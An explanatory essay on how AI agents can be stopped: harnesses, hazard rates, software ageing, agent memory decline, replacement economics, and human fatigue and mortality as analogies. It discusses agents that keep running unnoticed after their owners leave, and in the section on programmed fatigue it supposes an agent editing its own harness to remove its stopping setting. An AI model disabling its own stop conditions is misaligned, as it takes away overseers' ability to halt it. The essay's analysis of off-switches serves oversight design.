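# Shutdown conditions and off-switches for AI systems that do not degrade over time

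## What it means for an AI system to stop

People stop working because they tire, get bored, run out of money or die. A trained AI model has no close equivalent. The numbers that make it up do not wear with use, and a copy loaded ten years from now will compute the same function as today's. Something else therefore has to stop it, usually a rule that ends the work or a person who switches the system off. Reliability engineers and theorists of rational agents study how to build such stops, how they fail, and whether every system should have one, and researchers now also run experiments on working models.

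A company might set up an AI agent to keep its supplier records correct. When a supplier emails a new address, the agent checks the message against the database and edits the entry. The task has no end point, because suppliers keep moving, merging and changing banks. If the employee who wrote the instruction leaves the company, the agent will keep editing entries, perhaps with nobody left who remembers why it has its permissions.

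The company is invented, but its kind of product is ordinary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Of the 13 that businesses use to automate workflows, eight work by connecting to customer databases and updating records. Six of the 30 can start work when an event occurs, such as a new email or a database change, and carry it out with no human involved.

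In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an early public discussion of the problem, Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, warned that an AI agent can keep running when "whoever got it started might be long gone". Someone could buy ten years of computing in advance, he said, and people who later wanted to stop the program might struggle to find out where it was running.

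### Model, harness, agent and run

The supplier agent contains a large language model, which takes in a text and returns another. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write this as y = LM(c), where c is the context (everything the model receives) and y is the output. The model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers set by training that determine how likely each output is for a given context. They are stored in a file, and using the model reads that file without changing it.

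A model alone hardly raises the problem of stopping. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says of such a model: "It answers one prompt and stops." *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise says that a language model does not by itself keep acting and observing in a loop, and so is not yet an agent.

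The harness supplies the loop. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and determines whether the loop continues. For the supplier agent it works roughly like this:

1. The harness puts the instruction, the supplier's email and the current database entry into the context and calls the model.
2. The model's output contains a request to use a tool, say to change the address field.
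3. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
4. This repeats until something in the harness ends it.

An agent consists of a model and a harness. Pan and colleagues list what a harness determines, from what input the model receives to how the agent recovers from failures, and they include "when execution may stop". Whether an agent continues therefore depends largely on ordinary software that the company or its supplier can read and change. The model's parameters also have an influence, since the model can produce an output that means "finished", but the harness determines what happens next.

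A run is one continuous execution of an agent, from start to stop, including the context and memory it builds up. A chat assistant performs a set of actions and then waits for the user's next message. With the supplier agent, each incoming email starts a run that ends a few minutes later, and nothing executes for most of the day. The company could also have set it up as a single run that never ends and checks the inbox every minute. Suppliers would notice little difference, but the agent's context would keep accumulating.

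A run can continue after a crash if the record of what it has done survives. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a service that keeps the log of everything that has happened outside the harness. When a harness crashes, the service starts a new one, which reads the log and resumes from the last event. An older design kept everything in one container, a sealed-off software environment, so a container failure ended the whole session, which is one kind of accidental stop that the newer design prevents.

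### Five things "it stopped" can mean

If someone at the company reports that the supplier agent has stopped, they may mean only that it has ended a task, such as updating one address. An agent can also end a task without completing it. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so they added context resets to the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, and the resets were no longer needed.

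Stopping can also mean that a run has ended. The harness no longer calls the model, and nothing executes. This is a weak stop for an agent triggered by events such as incoming email, because the next email starts a new run.

A stronger stop is to withdraw the deployment. The company removes the agent's configuration and triggers, so emails no longer start a run. Staufer and colleagues report that some business platforms offer only a choice between stopping all agents and retracting the deployment, so a manager can't halt one bad run without stopping other work too. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and none for four that execute tasks autonomously. They read documents and did not test the products, so some of these agents may have an undocumented stop button.

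Someone may instead have revoked the agent's credentials, the passwords or tokens that let it into the database. The agent's loop can keep running, and the company can keep paying for it, but every attempted edit fails. In Anthropic's service, the credentials stay in a vault outside the environment where the model's code runs, and a separate program fetches them when a tool needs them. An administrator who controls such a vault could in principle cut off the agent's access without changing the agent itself. A company can also make the mistake of withdrawing a deployment but leaving its credentials valid, which lets other software use them.

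The last meaning is that someone has deleted the parameters. The company in the example probably could not do this, because it rents the model from a provider and never holds the file. Providers may have decided against it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment covers Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to make capacity for new ones, rather than because of wear, and that it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

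### What "does not degrade" means

Whether a system degrades depends on its hazard rate, the chance that a system still working now fails in the next period. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards institute, stresses that this rate is calculated only from the units still working. If a firm installs 1,000 pumps and 200 fail in the first year, 800 remain. If 16 of those fail in the thirteenth month, the hazard rate for that month is 2%. Two years later, 300 pumps are left and 15 of them fail in a month. That is one fewer failure than before, but the hazard rate has risen to 5%, which means the pumps are wearing out.

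A system is non-degrading if its hazard rate does not rise with time in service. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance that the system fails in period t, given that it was working when the period began, so h(t+1) is never greater than h(t) in a non-degrading system. NIST describes the usual curve for manufactured products as a bathtub, with frequent failures among new units, a level stretch for most of the product's life, and a climb as materials wear out. The curve for a non-degrading system does not have this final climb.

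Not degrading over time is a weaker property than it may sound. A system with a steady hazard rate of 2% a month does not degrade, but it will still fail sooner or later. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a failure, which NIST leaves to the engineer and the customer to settle. For the supplier agent, a crash would count, and so presumably would saving the wrong bank account. The difference matters for stopping because a crash halts the agent, whereas an agent that has saved the wrong bank account goes on to the next supplier.

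The handbook uses "hazard rate" only for the first failures of units that are not repaired. It uses a separate rate of occurrence for failures of repairable systems, which include an agent that restarts after a crash. The basic idea still applies well enough to such an agent, because once restarted it is again a working system that may fail next month, and NIST notes that repairable systems also show the bathtub shape.

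Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant hazard rate, which a reader could mistake for evidence that they do not degrade over time. But Ord measures time by how long a human would need for the task, not by months since the agent was installed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites later fits in which the hazard falls as a task goes on, and reports that Ord now accepts this. It then argues that success rates across many tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within each one. If some tasks are hard and some easy, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the average hazard seems to fall even when it is constant on every task. Neither a constant nor a falling hazard within tasks would show whether an agent makes more mistakes in its third year than in its first week.

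A model's parameters fit the definition about as well as anything does. It is less clear whether the whole agent fits it, since its database changes and its memory grows.

### Four ways of bringing a stop about

The means of stopping a system differ in who decides, when they decide, and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Way of stopping | Who decides | When | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping condition: a rule inside a system or its harness that ends a run without anyone intervening | Whoever writes the rule | In advance | Yes, by starting a new run or resuming the old one |
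| Off-switch: a means by which an authorised person stops a system from outside | The person at the switch | On the spot | Usually, by restarting |
| Expiry: a date or event after which a system stops unless someone renews its permission to run | Whoever sets the limit, and later whoever renews or declines to | In advance, and again at each renewal | Yes, by renewing late |
| Retirement: the withdrawal of a model from service, whether or not its parameters are kept | The model's provider | Typically on an announced date | Only while someone still has the parameters |

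"Reversible" here refers to the system, not to the effects of its actions. If the agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, a restart or renewal will not bring the money back.

Losing the supplier agent's owner affects off-switches, stopping conditions and expiry differently. An off-switch works only if somebody knows it exists and has the right to use it, and the company may just have lost that person. A stopping condition works without anyone present, but only in circumstances its author foresaw. "Stop when every record is correct" ends each run but doesn't prevent the next email from starting another. Expiry makes the agent stop by default, so it doesn't keep running through neglect. Zittrain's proposed limit on an agent's steps, which only a human can lift, works on the same principle. The drawback of expiry is that a useful agent also stops if everyone forgets to renew it.

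Retirement can be the most final of the four for the model, but it may barely affect the agent. Anthropic tells customers to move their code to a recommended replacement before it retires a model. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed let users choose among models from different providers. The supplier agent could run on several models in succession, with the same instruction and permissions, without anyone having to ask again whether the company still wants it.

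An AI system that does not wear out may still need to be stopped for other reasons. If the agent is no more likely to fail in its fifth year than in its first week, the company has no reason to replace it at a set age, as it would a pump. But the company might be sold, move its records to another system, or discover that the agent has misread one kind of invoice from the beginning. The absence of wear can also make a system harder to stop. A forgotten pump will eventually seize up, but a forgotten agent with crash recovery, a replaceable model and a paid-up account may keep editing records for years, and nobody can switch it off until someone notices it is there.

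## What wears out in an AI system and what does not

The supplier agent may not work as well in its fifth year as in its first week, even though its parameters should be unchanged. The computers it runs on will have worn, the software that serves the model may have leaked memory, the agent will have rewritten its notes many times, and the suppliers will have changed. A restart reverses only some of these changes.

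### Parameters and hardware

A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills a file of about 14 gigabytes. Copying the file does not degrade it, because each bit is either 0 or 1 and can be copied exactly. Disks sometimes corrupt files, but a checksum (a short number that a program calculates from the whole file) will reveal nearly any change, and the operator can then load another copy. A different chip may round the arithmetic differently and produce slightly different outputs, whatever the file's age.

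Hardware does wear out. Yamakawa (2024) points out in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that AI software can move between machines, while a living thing cannot leave its body, but that the software always needs some machine to run on. AI systems today depend on people to predict when the machines will fail, stock spare parts, supply electricity and keep the chip factories running. Yamakawa's estimate that AI systems might need more than a century to do all this without people deserves little weight, because he got it by asking chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology.

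Hardware wear is a poor substitute for a stopping condition. When a server in a data centre fails, the provider can move its work to another server, and the company renting the model may never find out. Each machine's failure rate may follow the bathtub curve, rising near the end of its life. But a large fleet contains machines of every age, so if technicians keep replacing the ones that fail, the fleet's overall failure rate can stay roughly level.

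### Software that fails because nobody restarted it

Software can get worse the longer it runs, even though it has no moving parts. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was guarding the air base there, but its computer failed to track the Scud and the battery never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how long the battery had been running.

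The computer counted time in tenths of a second from its last start. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part. Its arithmetic registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and the error grew in proportion to the count. The computer used the result to place its "range gate", the area of sky where it would look for the missile, so an error in time became an error in position.

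| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials wrote a software correction, but they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long and did not work out when the error would become disabling. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. American commanders had decided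 against attaching data recorders to their batteries because they feared that the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown.

In 2015 Boeing reported a related fault in its 787 airliner, found in laboratory testing. Each of the units that control the aircraft's generators contained a counter that overflowed (ran past the largest number it could hold) after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. The figure probably comes from a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second, which overflows after 248.6 days. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all have entered failsafe mode together, whether in flight or on the ground, and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating-current power. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to power the aircraft down at least every 120 days (Federal Register,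 2015). It estimated the cost at $85, for one hour's labour.

Having four units does not protect against a fault that they all share and that occurs at a set time. Copies of one AI model have a similar weakness, since an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

The power-downs were a temporary fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) ordered new software for the control units, at an estimated five hours' labour per aircraft, and airlines that installed it could drop the 120-day routine. A 2020 FAA directive with the same title addressed another problem on the 787, which might lose a function that checks whether data on its network are out of date after 51 days of continuous power. The FAA again told airlines to switch the power off and on at intervals.

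Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. Trivedi (2021), a reliability researcher, defines an ageing-related bug as a fault that lets errors accumulate in a program or the environment it runs in until the program fails more often or performs worse. He notes that the software only appears to age, because nothing physical deteriorates. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* attributes ageing to exhausted operating-system resources, corrupted data and accumulated numerical error, the last of which was the Patriot's problem. The standard remedy, rejuvenation, is to occasionally stop the program, clean up its state and restart it.

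Rejuvenation postpones the problem but doesn't remove the bug. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) measured how long a phone could run before parts of its apps took 200 milliseconds longer to open than they had at first. Rejuvenation lengthened that time by 87% on average.

In both the Patriot and the 787, the danger depended on the time since the last restart, not on the age of the equipment. A new Patriot battery would still have lost track of the Scud after running for 100 hours, and rebooting a ten-year-old one an hour earlier would have prevented that failure. A claim that a system does not degrade with "time in service" therefore has to specify whether that time is counted from installation or from the last restart.

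The programs that serve language models age too, though the measured effects are small. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) reports six 36-hour runs of the same seven-billion-parameter model. In every run, the serving program's memory use grew, at rates between 1.8 and 157 kilobytes an hour. Even at the highest rate, the program would take about nine months to use an extra gigabyte, and users would have noticed almost no slowdown. Because the rates differed nearly a hundredfold while the parameters and computations stayed the same, Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the growth to the software around the model.

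One server in the study leaked memory faster under a light load than a heavy one, at 103 kilobytes an hour against 31, which suggests that how long a server runs matters more than how many requests it handles. The study ran each configuration only once, and a day and a half is too short to reveal slower kinds of ageing.

Software that language models write can also age. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports 48-hour tests of four such applications, each in three programming languages. Memory use rose in most combinations of application and language, and human-written versions also showed symptoms of ageing.

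### Context and memory

A restart deals with leaks and counters, but it may do little for an agent that keeps notes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested how well agents with frozen parameters remember facts over 50 to 200 sessions. They generated artificial histories, such as a person's budget and diet or a company's project decisions. They planted facts in them, revised some in later sessions and surrounded others with similar facts. Each history in the main experiment had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent answered questions with known answers at ten points from session 8 to session 50, and a program marked the replies.

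Accuracy fell overall, but the cause depended on how the agent stored its history. Some agents kept a running summary, and when GPT-4o mini wrote it, 88% of the planted facts had disappeared from it by the last session. Other agents kept the whole history and searched it for relevant passages. The simplest of these lost no facts, but its search increasingly returned the wrong passage. That agent's accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50, and it gave an outdated value for more than half of the facts that had changed.

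A larger context does not fully solve this. Even agents with the entire history in context did worse at counting items as the number of items grew. They also had trouble with questions that require working through all the updates, such as what a value had been before it changed.

A user might not notice the decline. The search-based agent rarely reported that it had no answer, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. The experiment may exaggerate this, because its instructions asked for a bare value, which discouraged any other response. The equivalent failure for the supplier agent would be entering one supplier's bank account under another's name, with no error message.

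A better model helped only when the model itself handled the agent's memory. In agents that wrote their own notes, switching from GPT-4o mini to the newer GPT-6 Luna cut the share of lost facts from 76% to 9%. The simple search-based agent declined by 37 points with either model.

Zhu and colleagues also swapped the model partway through, at session 30, and compared this with a run that had no swap. The search-based memories barely changed. Where a model kept rewriting the memory, the swap could increase or reduce the loss of stored facts. In the worst case, with a Claude model, the agent lost a further 64% of them, and in the best case the swap reduced the loss by 21 percentage points. A company that moves its agent to a new model when the provider retires the old one could therefore lose part of what the agent had recorded, even if the new model is better.

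The histories were artificial, and a busy office agent might get through 50 sessions in a week, so the percentages don't show how an agent would fare after five years. The tests also measured memory for facts and not goal drift, a separate problem in which an agent gradually moves away from the objective its user set. The supplier agent could remember every address correctly and still shift from keeping the records accurate to clearing the inbox quickly. If the drift came from material in the context, starting a new run with the original instruction should remove it. But if the agent had written the altered objective into its notes, the new run would pick it up again.

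### A fixed model in a changing world

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions, where they faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. According to GAO, the effect of the clock error grew with both the running time and the speed of the target. The flaw would have mattered much less in the use the designers expected.

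A language model has a similar problem, because its parameters reflect the world only up to the end of its training. Suppliers adopt new invoice formats, countries change how they number bank accounts, and fraudsters learn which wording gets past the agent. The agent then becomes more likely to make a mistake, so it does not meet the definition of a non-degrading system, even though no part of it has worn out.

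Replacing the old copy with a new one of the same model does not help, because the new copy is just as out of date as one that has run for five years. The company should update the agent with current information, new instructions or a newer model, or take it off the job.

### Which decline a fresh run cures

| What declines | Does a fresh run cure it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | Replacing the machine |
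| State of the running software, such as clocks and leaked memory | Yes, until it builds up again, provided the restart includes the affected program | Repairing the fault |
| Context | Yes, unless the new run reloads the old material | Keeping less in the context |
| Stored memory | No, if the new run reads the same store | Rebuilding the store from the original records |
| Fit with the world | No | Updating the information, instructions or model |

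Crash recovery can undo this kind of cure. Resuming from a log, as Anthropic's service does, protects the agent's work, but if the new harness reloads all the old material into the context, it also brings back whatever was misleading the agent. Wiping both the context and the memory would avoid this, but it would also delete everything useful that the agent had recorded.

Keeping the original records makes it possible to replace an agent's faulty notes. In one diagnostic test, Zhu and colleagues bypassed the agent's memory and gave it the relevant passages of the original history. When the agent then correctly answered a question that its stored notes had not been enough to answer, the information was still recoverable. An operator who has kept the suppliers' emails could therefore discard the agent's notes and have it write new ones, which isn't possible from the notes alone.

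### When age makes no difference

Suppose the company restarts the software on schedule, its provider replaces worn machines, and somebody keeps the agent's records and instructions up to date. *A Long-Run Persistence Theory for AI Systems* (Yaman Kayadibi, 2026) proves that an AI system's "age" can stay bounded over endless cycles, although this follows from a scoring formula with a built-in maximum. Even if the system never gets worse, the agent may have a small, steady chance of doing something seriously wrong on any given day.

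Call the daily chance of failure p, and assume that it is the same every day and doesn't depend on what happened before. The chance of getting through n days without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If the agent has already survived n days, its chance of surviving m more is:

(1 − p)^(n+m) / (1 − p)^n = (1 − p)^m

The n has dropped out, so an old agent has the same prospects as a new one.

Even if an agent is no more dangerous on its last day than on its first, the chance that it has failed at least once grows the longer it runs. If the chance of failure each day is p, the chance of at least one failure in n days is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.0001, this comes to 3.6% in a year, about 31% in ten years and 97% in a hundred. Running more copies has the same effect. If their failures were independent, a thousand copies would accumulate ten years of exposure in less than four days.

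In the 1960s the mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan studied when it pays to replace a part that still works. Suppose that a planned replacement costs c and that a failure costs a larger sum C, which includes the replacement. The owner replaces each unit after T days, or when it fails if that happens sooner. Write q for 1 − p, the chance of surviving one day. Then:

- the expected cost of one unit is C(1 − q^T) + c·q^T;
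- its expected life is (1 − q^T)/p days;
- dividing the cost by the life gives an average daily cost of pC + pc·q^T/(1 − q^T).

The first term in the daily cost covers failures and does not depend on T. The second covers planned replacements, and it is always positive but shrinks towards zero as T grows. The cheapest policy is therefore never to replace a working unit because of its age.

With p at 0.0001, C at $10,000 and c at $1,000, failures cost $1 a day regardless of the replacement schedule. Replacing the unit every year adds $2.69 a day, and replacing it every ten years adds 23 cents. If the hazard rises with age, early replacement prevents some failures and can be worth its price. Replacement does harm when the hazard falls with age, because a new unit is more likely to fail than the one it replaces.

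In practice nobody knows p for an AI agent, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a daily risk of 0.0008, eight times the risk in the example, would have about a one in twenty chance of going ten years (3,650 days) without a failure, and about a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next ten. A clean record still gives the company a reason to prefer the old agent to an untested one, as long as the work hasn't changed in the meantime.

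If the hazard is constant, shutting the supplier agent down every night and starting an identical one in the morning does not lower its risk per day of work. A stop can lower the risk by resetting a state that has gone wrong, as a reboot would have done at Dhahran, or by giving engineers the chance to change the system, as Boeing did with the 787's software.

A stop can also give someone time to check the agent's work, which matters when a failure has no obvious signs. If the agent misreads one kind of invoice, it will keep misreading it until somebody catches the mistake, and restarting the agent without a check won't fix that.

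Finally, stopping the agent can end the exposure to risk. If the company needs the agent for only two years and then withdraws it, the chance of a failure is 7%, compared with 31% if it runs for ten. Withdrawing the agent early does not make it safer on the days it runs. The company also avoids the other eight years of risk only if any replacement is no riskier than the agent.

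## Why people stop, and where the comparison with AI fails

Suppose the company had given its supplier records to a clerk instead of an agent. She would go home at six, take holidays, complain when the work became dull, and eventually change jobs or retire. Nobody would have to design these stops, and they would give other people a chance to look at the work. A colleague covering for her in August might ask why the company pays one supplier twice, and her successor might ask whether anyone still reads the records.

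People stop because of tiredness, boredom, competing goals, lack of money or death. The agent has no such interruptions unless somebody builds them, and it isn't obvious which ones are worth imitating, because they stop people in different ways.

### Fatigue

A clerk who hasn't slept for 30 hours will make mistakes on invoices however much she wants to get them right. A well-rested clerk who has been checking invoices since nine in the morning may also feel tired, but it is harder to say what she has used up. *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity during simulated workdays, distinguishes between central fatigue, which can come from lost sleep, and motivational fatigue, which comes from mental effort.

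Ego depletion, a theory psychologists introduced in 1998, is one influential explanation of how effort tires people. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so a person who has just used self-control on one task will have less of it for the next.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed an explanation that doesn't need a shrinking resource. The mental processes that people use to plan and concentrate can serve only a few tasks at once. While the clerk uses them on invoices, she gives up what she would gain from their next-best use, which is the opportunity cost of carrying on. Her brain weighs this cost against the benefits of the task. She feels the result as effort, which pushes her to put less into the invoices.

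The alternative could simply be daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. If another hour of invoices adds nothing to the clerk's pay, daydreaming looks better by comparison. The theory would also explain why she can be too tired for one more invoice but still go home and play chess. Under the depletion theory, her self-control would have to have recovered on the way home.

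The supplier agent doesn't face this trade-off because, unlike the clerk, it can be copied. When the company wants another job done, it can run a second copy of the model. Computing capacity does have competing uses, and Anthropic weighs opportunity cost when it retires old models to make room for new ones. But the provider makes that comparison, and nothing in the supplier agent tracks whether the chips it runs on could be put to more valuable use.

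### Boredom

Kurzban and colleagues explain boredom in much the same way as effort. In a commentary on their article, *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, Charney objects that this implies that no task is boring in itself. His counterexample is the vigilance task, which psychologists designed to be tedious. In it, a person has to keep watching for something that seldom happens.

Kurzban and colleagues could reply that a person staring at a blank screen would rather be daydreaming. But people can always daydream, so the same reply would apply to almost any tedious task, which makes it hard to test the two views against each other.

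Boredom can be useful to an employer, because bored people start asking questions. A clerk who gets the same automatic email 400 times will probably work out that something is wrong at the sender's end, or at least complain. An AI agent may process all 400 emails. A language model can write that it is bored, as people often do in the texts it learned from, but this won't end the run unless the harness responds to it. A programmer can make the harness stop after a certain number of identical actions, but this catches only the kinds of repetition the programmer anticipated.

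### When to leave a patch

The marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, describes when an animal should leave one patch of food, such as a berry bush, and look for another. Each patch yields food more slowly the longer the animal stays, and travelling to the next one takes time. The animal does best to leave when its current rate of feeding falls to the average rate it could achieve across the whole habitat, including travel time.

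In symbols, let t be the travel time and f(T) the food an animal gathers in T minutes at a patch. Its average rate is then:

R = f(T) / (t + T)

One more minute at the patch raises R only if that minute yields more than R. So the best time to leave is when the current yield, the slope of f, has dropped to R.

Suppose a woman picking berries gathers 20 in her first minute at a bush, 16 in the second, and fewer each minute after that. All the bushes are alike. The last two columns show the average number of berries she gathers per minute, counting the time she spends walking to the bush.

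| Minutes at the bush | Berries in the last minute | Total berries | Average with a 5-minute walk | Average with a 2-minute walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 48 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 57 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 64 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 69 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

If the bushes are five minutes apart, she should leave after five minutes. The fifth minute brings 7 berries, which is above her average, but a sixth would bring only 5. If they are two minutes apart, she should leave after three minutes, even though the bush still has plenty of fruit.

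*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* lists humans, monkeys, seals and plants among the organisms that behave as the theorem predicts. People follow it only roughly, though. In the experiment in *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, participants adjusted well to richer and poorer surroundings but tended to stay in a patch longer than was optimal.

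The theorem gives a reason to leave only if the yield falls. If a bush gave 20 berries every minute for ever, the picker's average would keep rising towards 20, and she should never move on. The supplier agent is in a similar position, because new emails keep arriving and the hundredth correction is worth about as much to the company as the first.

Even when the yield falls, the theorem explains only why the picker moves to another bush. She goes home because it is getting dark or because she has enough for her jam, and the formula includes neither reason.

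### A proposal to build fatigue in

People rarely pursue one aim to the exclusion of everything else. Muraven, a psychologist who helped develop the depletion theory, suggested in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) that AI designers copy the mechanism he thought was responsible for this. He wanted to prevent the kind of disaster that philosophers illustrate with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything people value.

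Muraven's agent would have several conflicting goals and pursue one at a time, suppressing the others to avoid distraction. The suppression would weaken over time, even if the environment hadn't changed and the work was going well, until another goal took over. He writes that people stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a little while. He expected interference from other goals to correct a badly specified goal in the long run.

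He gives no formula, but a simple version shows what the mechanism needs. Suppose that keeping the records accurate has a strength of 10 and removing duplicate entries has a strength of 4. Every hour the agent picks one of them at random, with a probability proportional to its strength. While the agent works on accuracy, it suppresses the other goal:

- Under full suppression, the weaker goal counts for 0 and the agent never switches to it.
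- Under half suppression, it counts for 2, and the chance of a switch is 2/12, or 17%.
- With no suppression left, it counts for 4, and the chance is 4/14, or 29%.

This agent will soon switch. But if it always picked the stronger goal, the loss of suppression would make no difference, because 4 is still less than 10. A designer would have to make the choice partly random, as here, or let neglected goals grow beyond their normal strength.

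An agent that switches goals has not shut down. If it moves from correcting addresses to removing duplicates, it is still running, still has access to the database and still costs money. A designer could make rest one of the goals, and the agent would suppress its other goals while it rested. But those goals would regain their strength in turn, and the same mechanism would then put the agent back to work.

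Switching also doesn't reliably correct a bad goal. The agent could return to the goal a few hours later, and some mistakes, such as a large payment to a fraudster, take only a minute. If the company runs ten copies that switch at different times, some of them will nearly always be pursuing the bad goal.

### What happened to the evidence on depletion

Muraven supported his proposal with what he called extensive evidence that people's self-control is limited and weakens with use. Much of that evidence has since come into question. An early meta-analysis of many experiments found a medium-sized effect, but later ones cast doubt on its size and found signs of bias.

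*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported one experiment run in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People who had first done a task requiring self-control performed 0.04 standard deviations worse on the next task than people who hadn't. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.15, so the true effect could well be zero.

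Critics complained that depletion researchers seldom used the tasks in that experiment. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked experts to suggest suitable ones for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). In 20 of the 36 laboratories, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, some of them under more demanding instructions, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. In the other 16, they wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then answered questions that required careful estimation.

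People who did the demanding versions found them harder and reported more frustration and somewhat more fatigue. But their later performance was only 0.06 standard deviations worse, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of roughly 0.3, the size the researchers expected. Muraven was one of the study's many authors, and the 86 participants from his own laboratory in the main analysis showed no sign of depletion.

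A small effect remains possible. People in the demanding condition gave up on the unsolvable puzzles about 27 seconds sooner, out of about 17 minutes. The main analysis left out 30% of participants under rules the researchers had set in advance. When Vohs and colleagues included them in an exploratory analysis, the effect size was 0.08 and statistically significant. A laboratory session also can't measure how well somebody resists distraction at the end of a ten-hour shift.

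The replications greatly weaken Muraven's reason for expecting the design to work, which was that the same mechanism already keeps people balanced. They don't prove Kurzban and colleagues right, and a programmer can still give an agent a fatigue process whether or not people have one.

### Fatigue as a setting

Even if programmed fatigue worked as Muraven hoped, it would be a number that somebody could change, whereas people get tired whether or not they want to. A nurse may badly want to stay awake for a patient's sake, and coffee will help for some hours, but eventually she will fall asleep.

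The company would have a reason to change the fatigue setting, since a tired agent gets less of its main job done. If a competitor turned the setting off and processed invoices twice as fast, the company might feel obliged to follow. An agent with permission to edit its own harness might also be able to change the setting. In Muraven's account, important goals or external rewards can temporarily override fatigue. The body limits how long people can keep this up, but in software that limit is also a setting that can be changed.

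Programmed fatigue may still be worth using even though people can remove it, just as smoke alarms save lives even though people can take out the batteries. But like any other stopping condition, it needs protection from whoever would benefit from removing it.

### Money

A person who runs out of money often has to abandon a project, however attached to it she is. Computing costs money too, and an operator can give an agent a fixed budget of time or tokens. But the operator usually pays, not the agent. Unlike a clerk who gives up her evening to work late, the agent loses nothing by continuing, so the cost restrains it only if somebody monitors the bill.

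Perhaps nobody is keeping track of what a small agent costs. If the supplier agent cost $3 a day, it would cost about $1,100 a year, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's computing bill, whereas the clerk's salary would come up whenever managers discussed the budget. In Zittrain's example, someone buys ten years of computing in advance, so no bill would prompt anybody to reconsider until the ten years were over.

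### A finite life

Death limits how long a person can hold a post or repeat a mistake. Successors may carry on the work, but they have to learn it, and some will ask why it is done. An operator can give an AI system a fixed lifespan, but somebody has to choose how long it lasts.

People who didn't die might still run out of reasons to go on. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay about a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three centuries, and everything bores her. When she needs another dose, she refuses it and dies.

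Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires, such as wanting to be warm and well fed, matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway. Others, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive. Williams called these categorical desires. He then posed a dilemma about someone who lives for ever. If her character stays the same, everything that could mean something to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character keeps changing to suit new interests, it is unclear why she should now care about the satisfactions of the person she will become.

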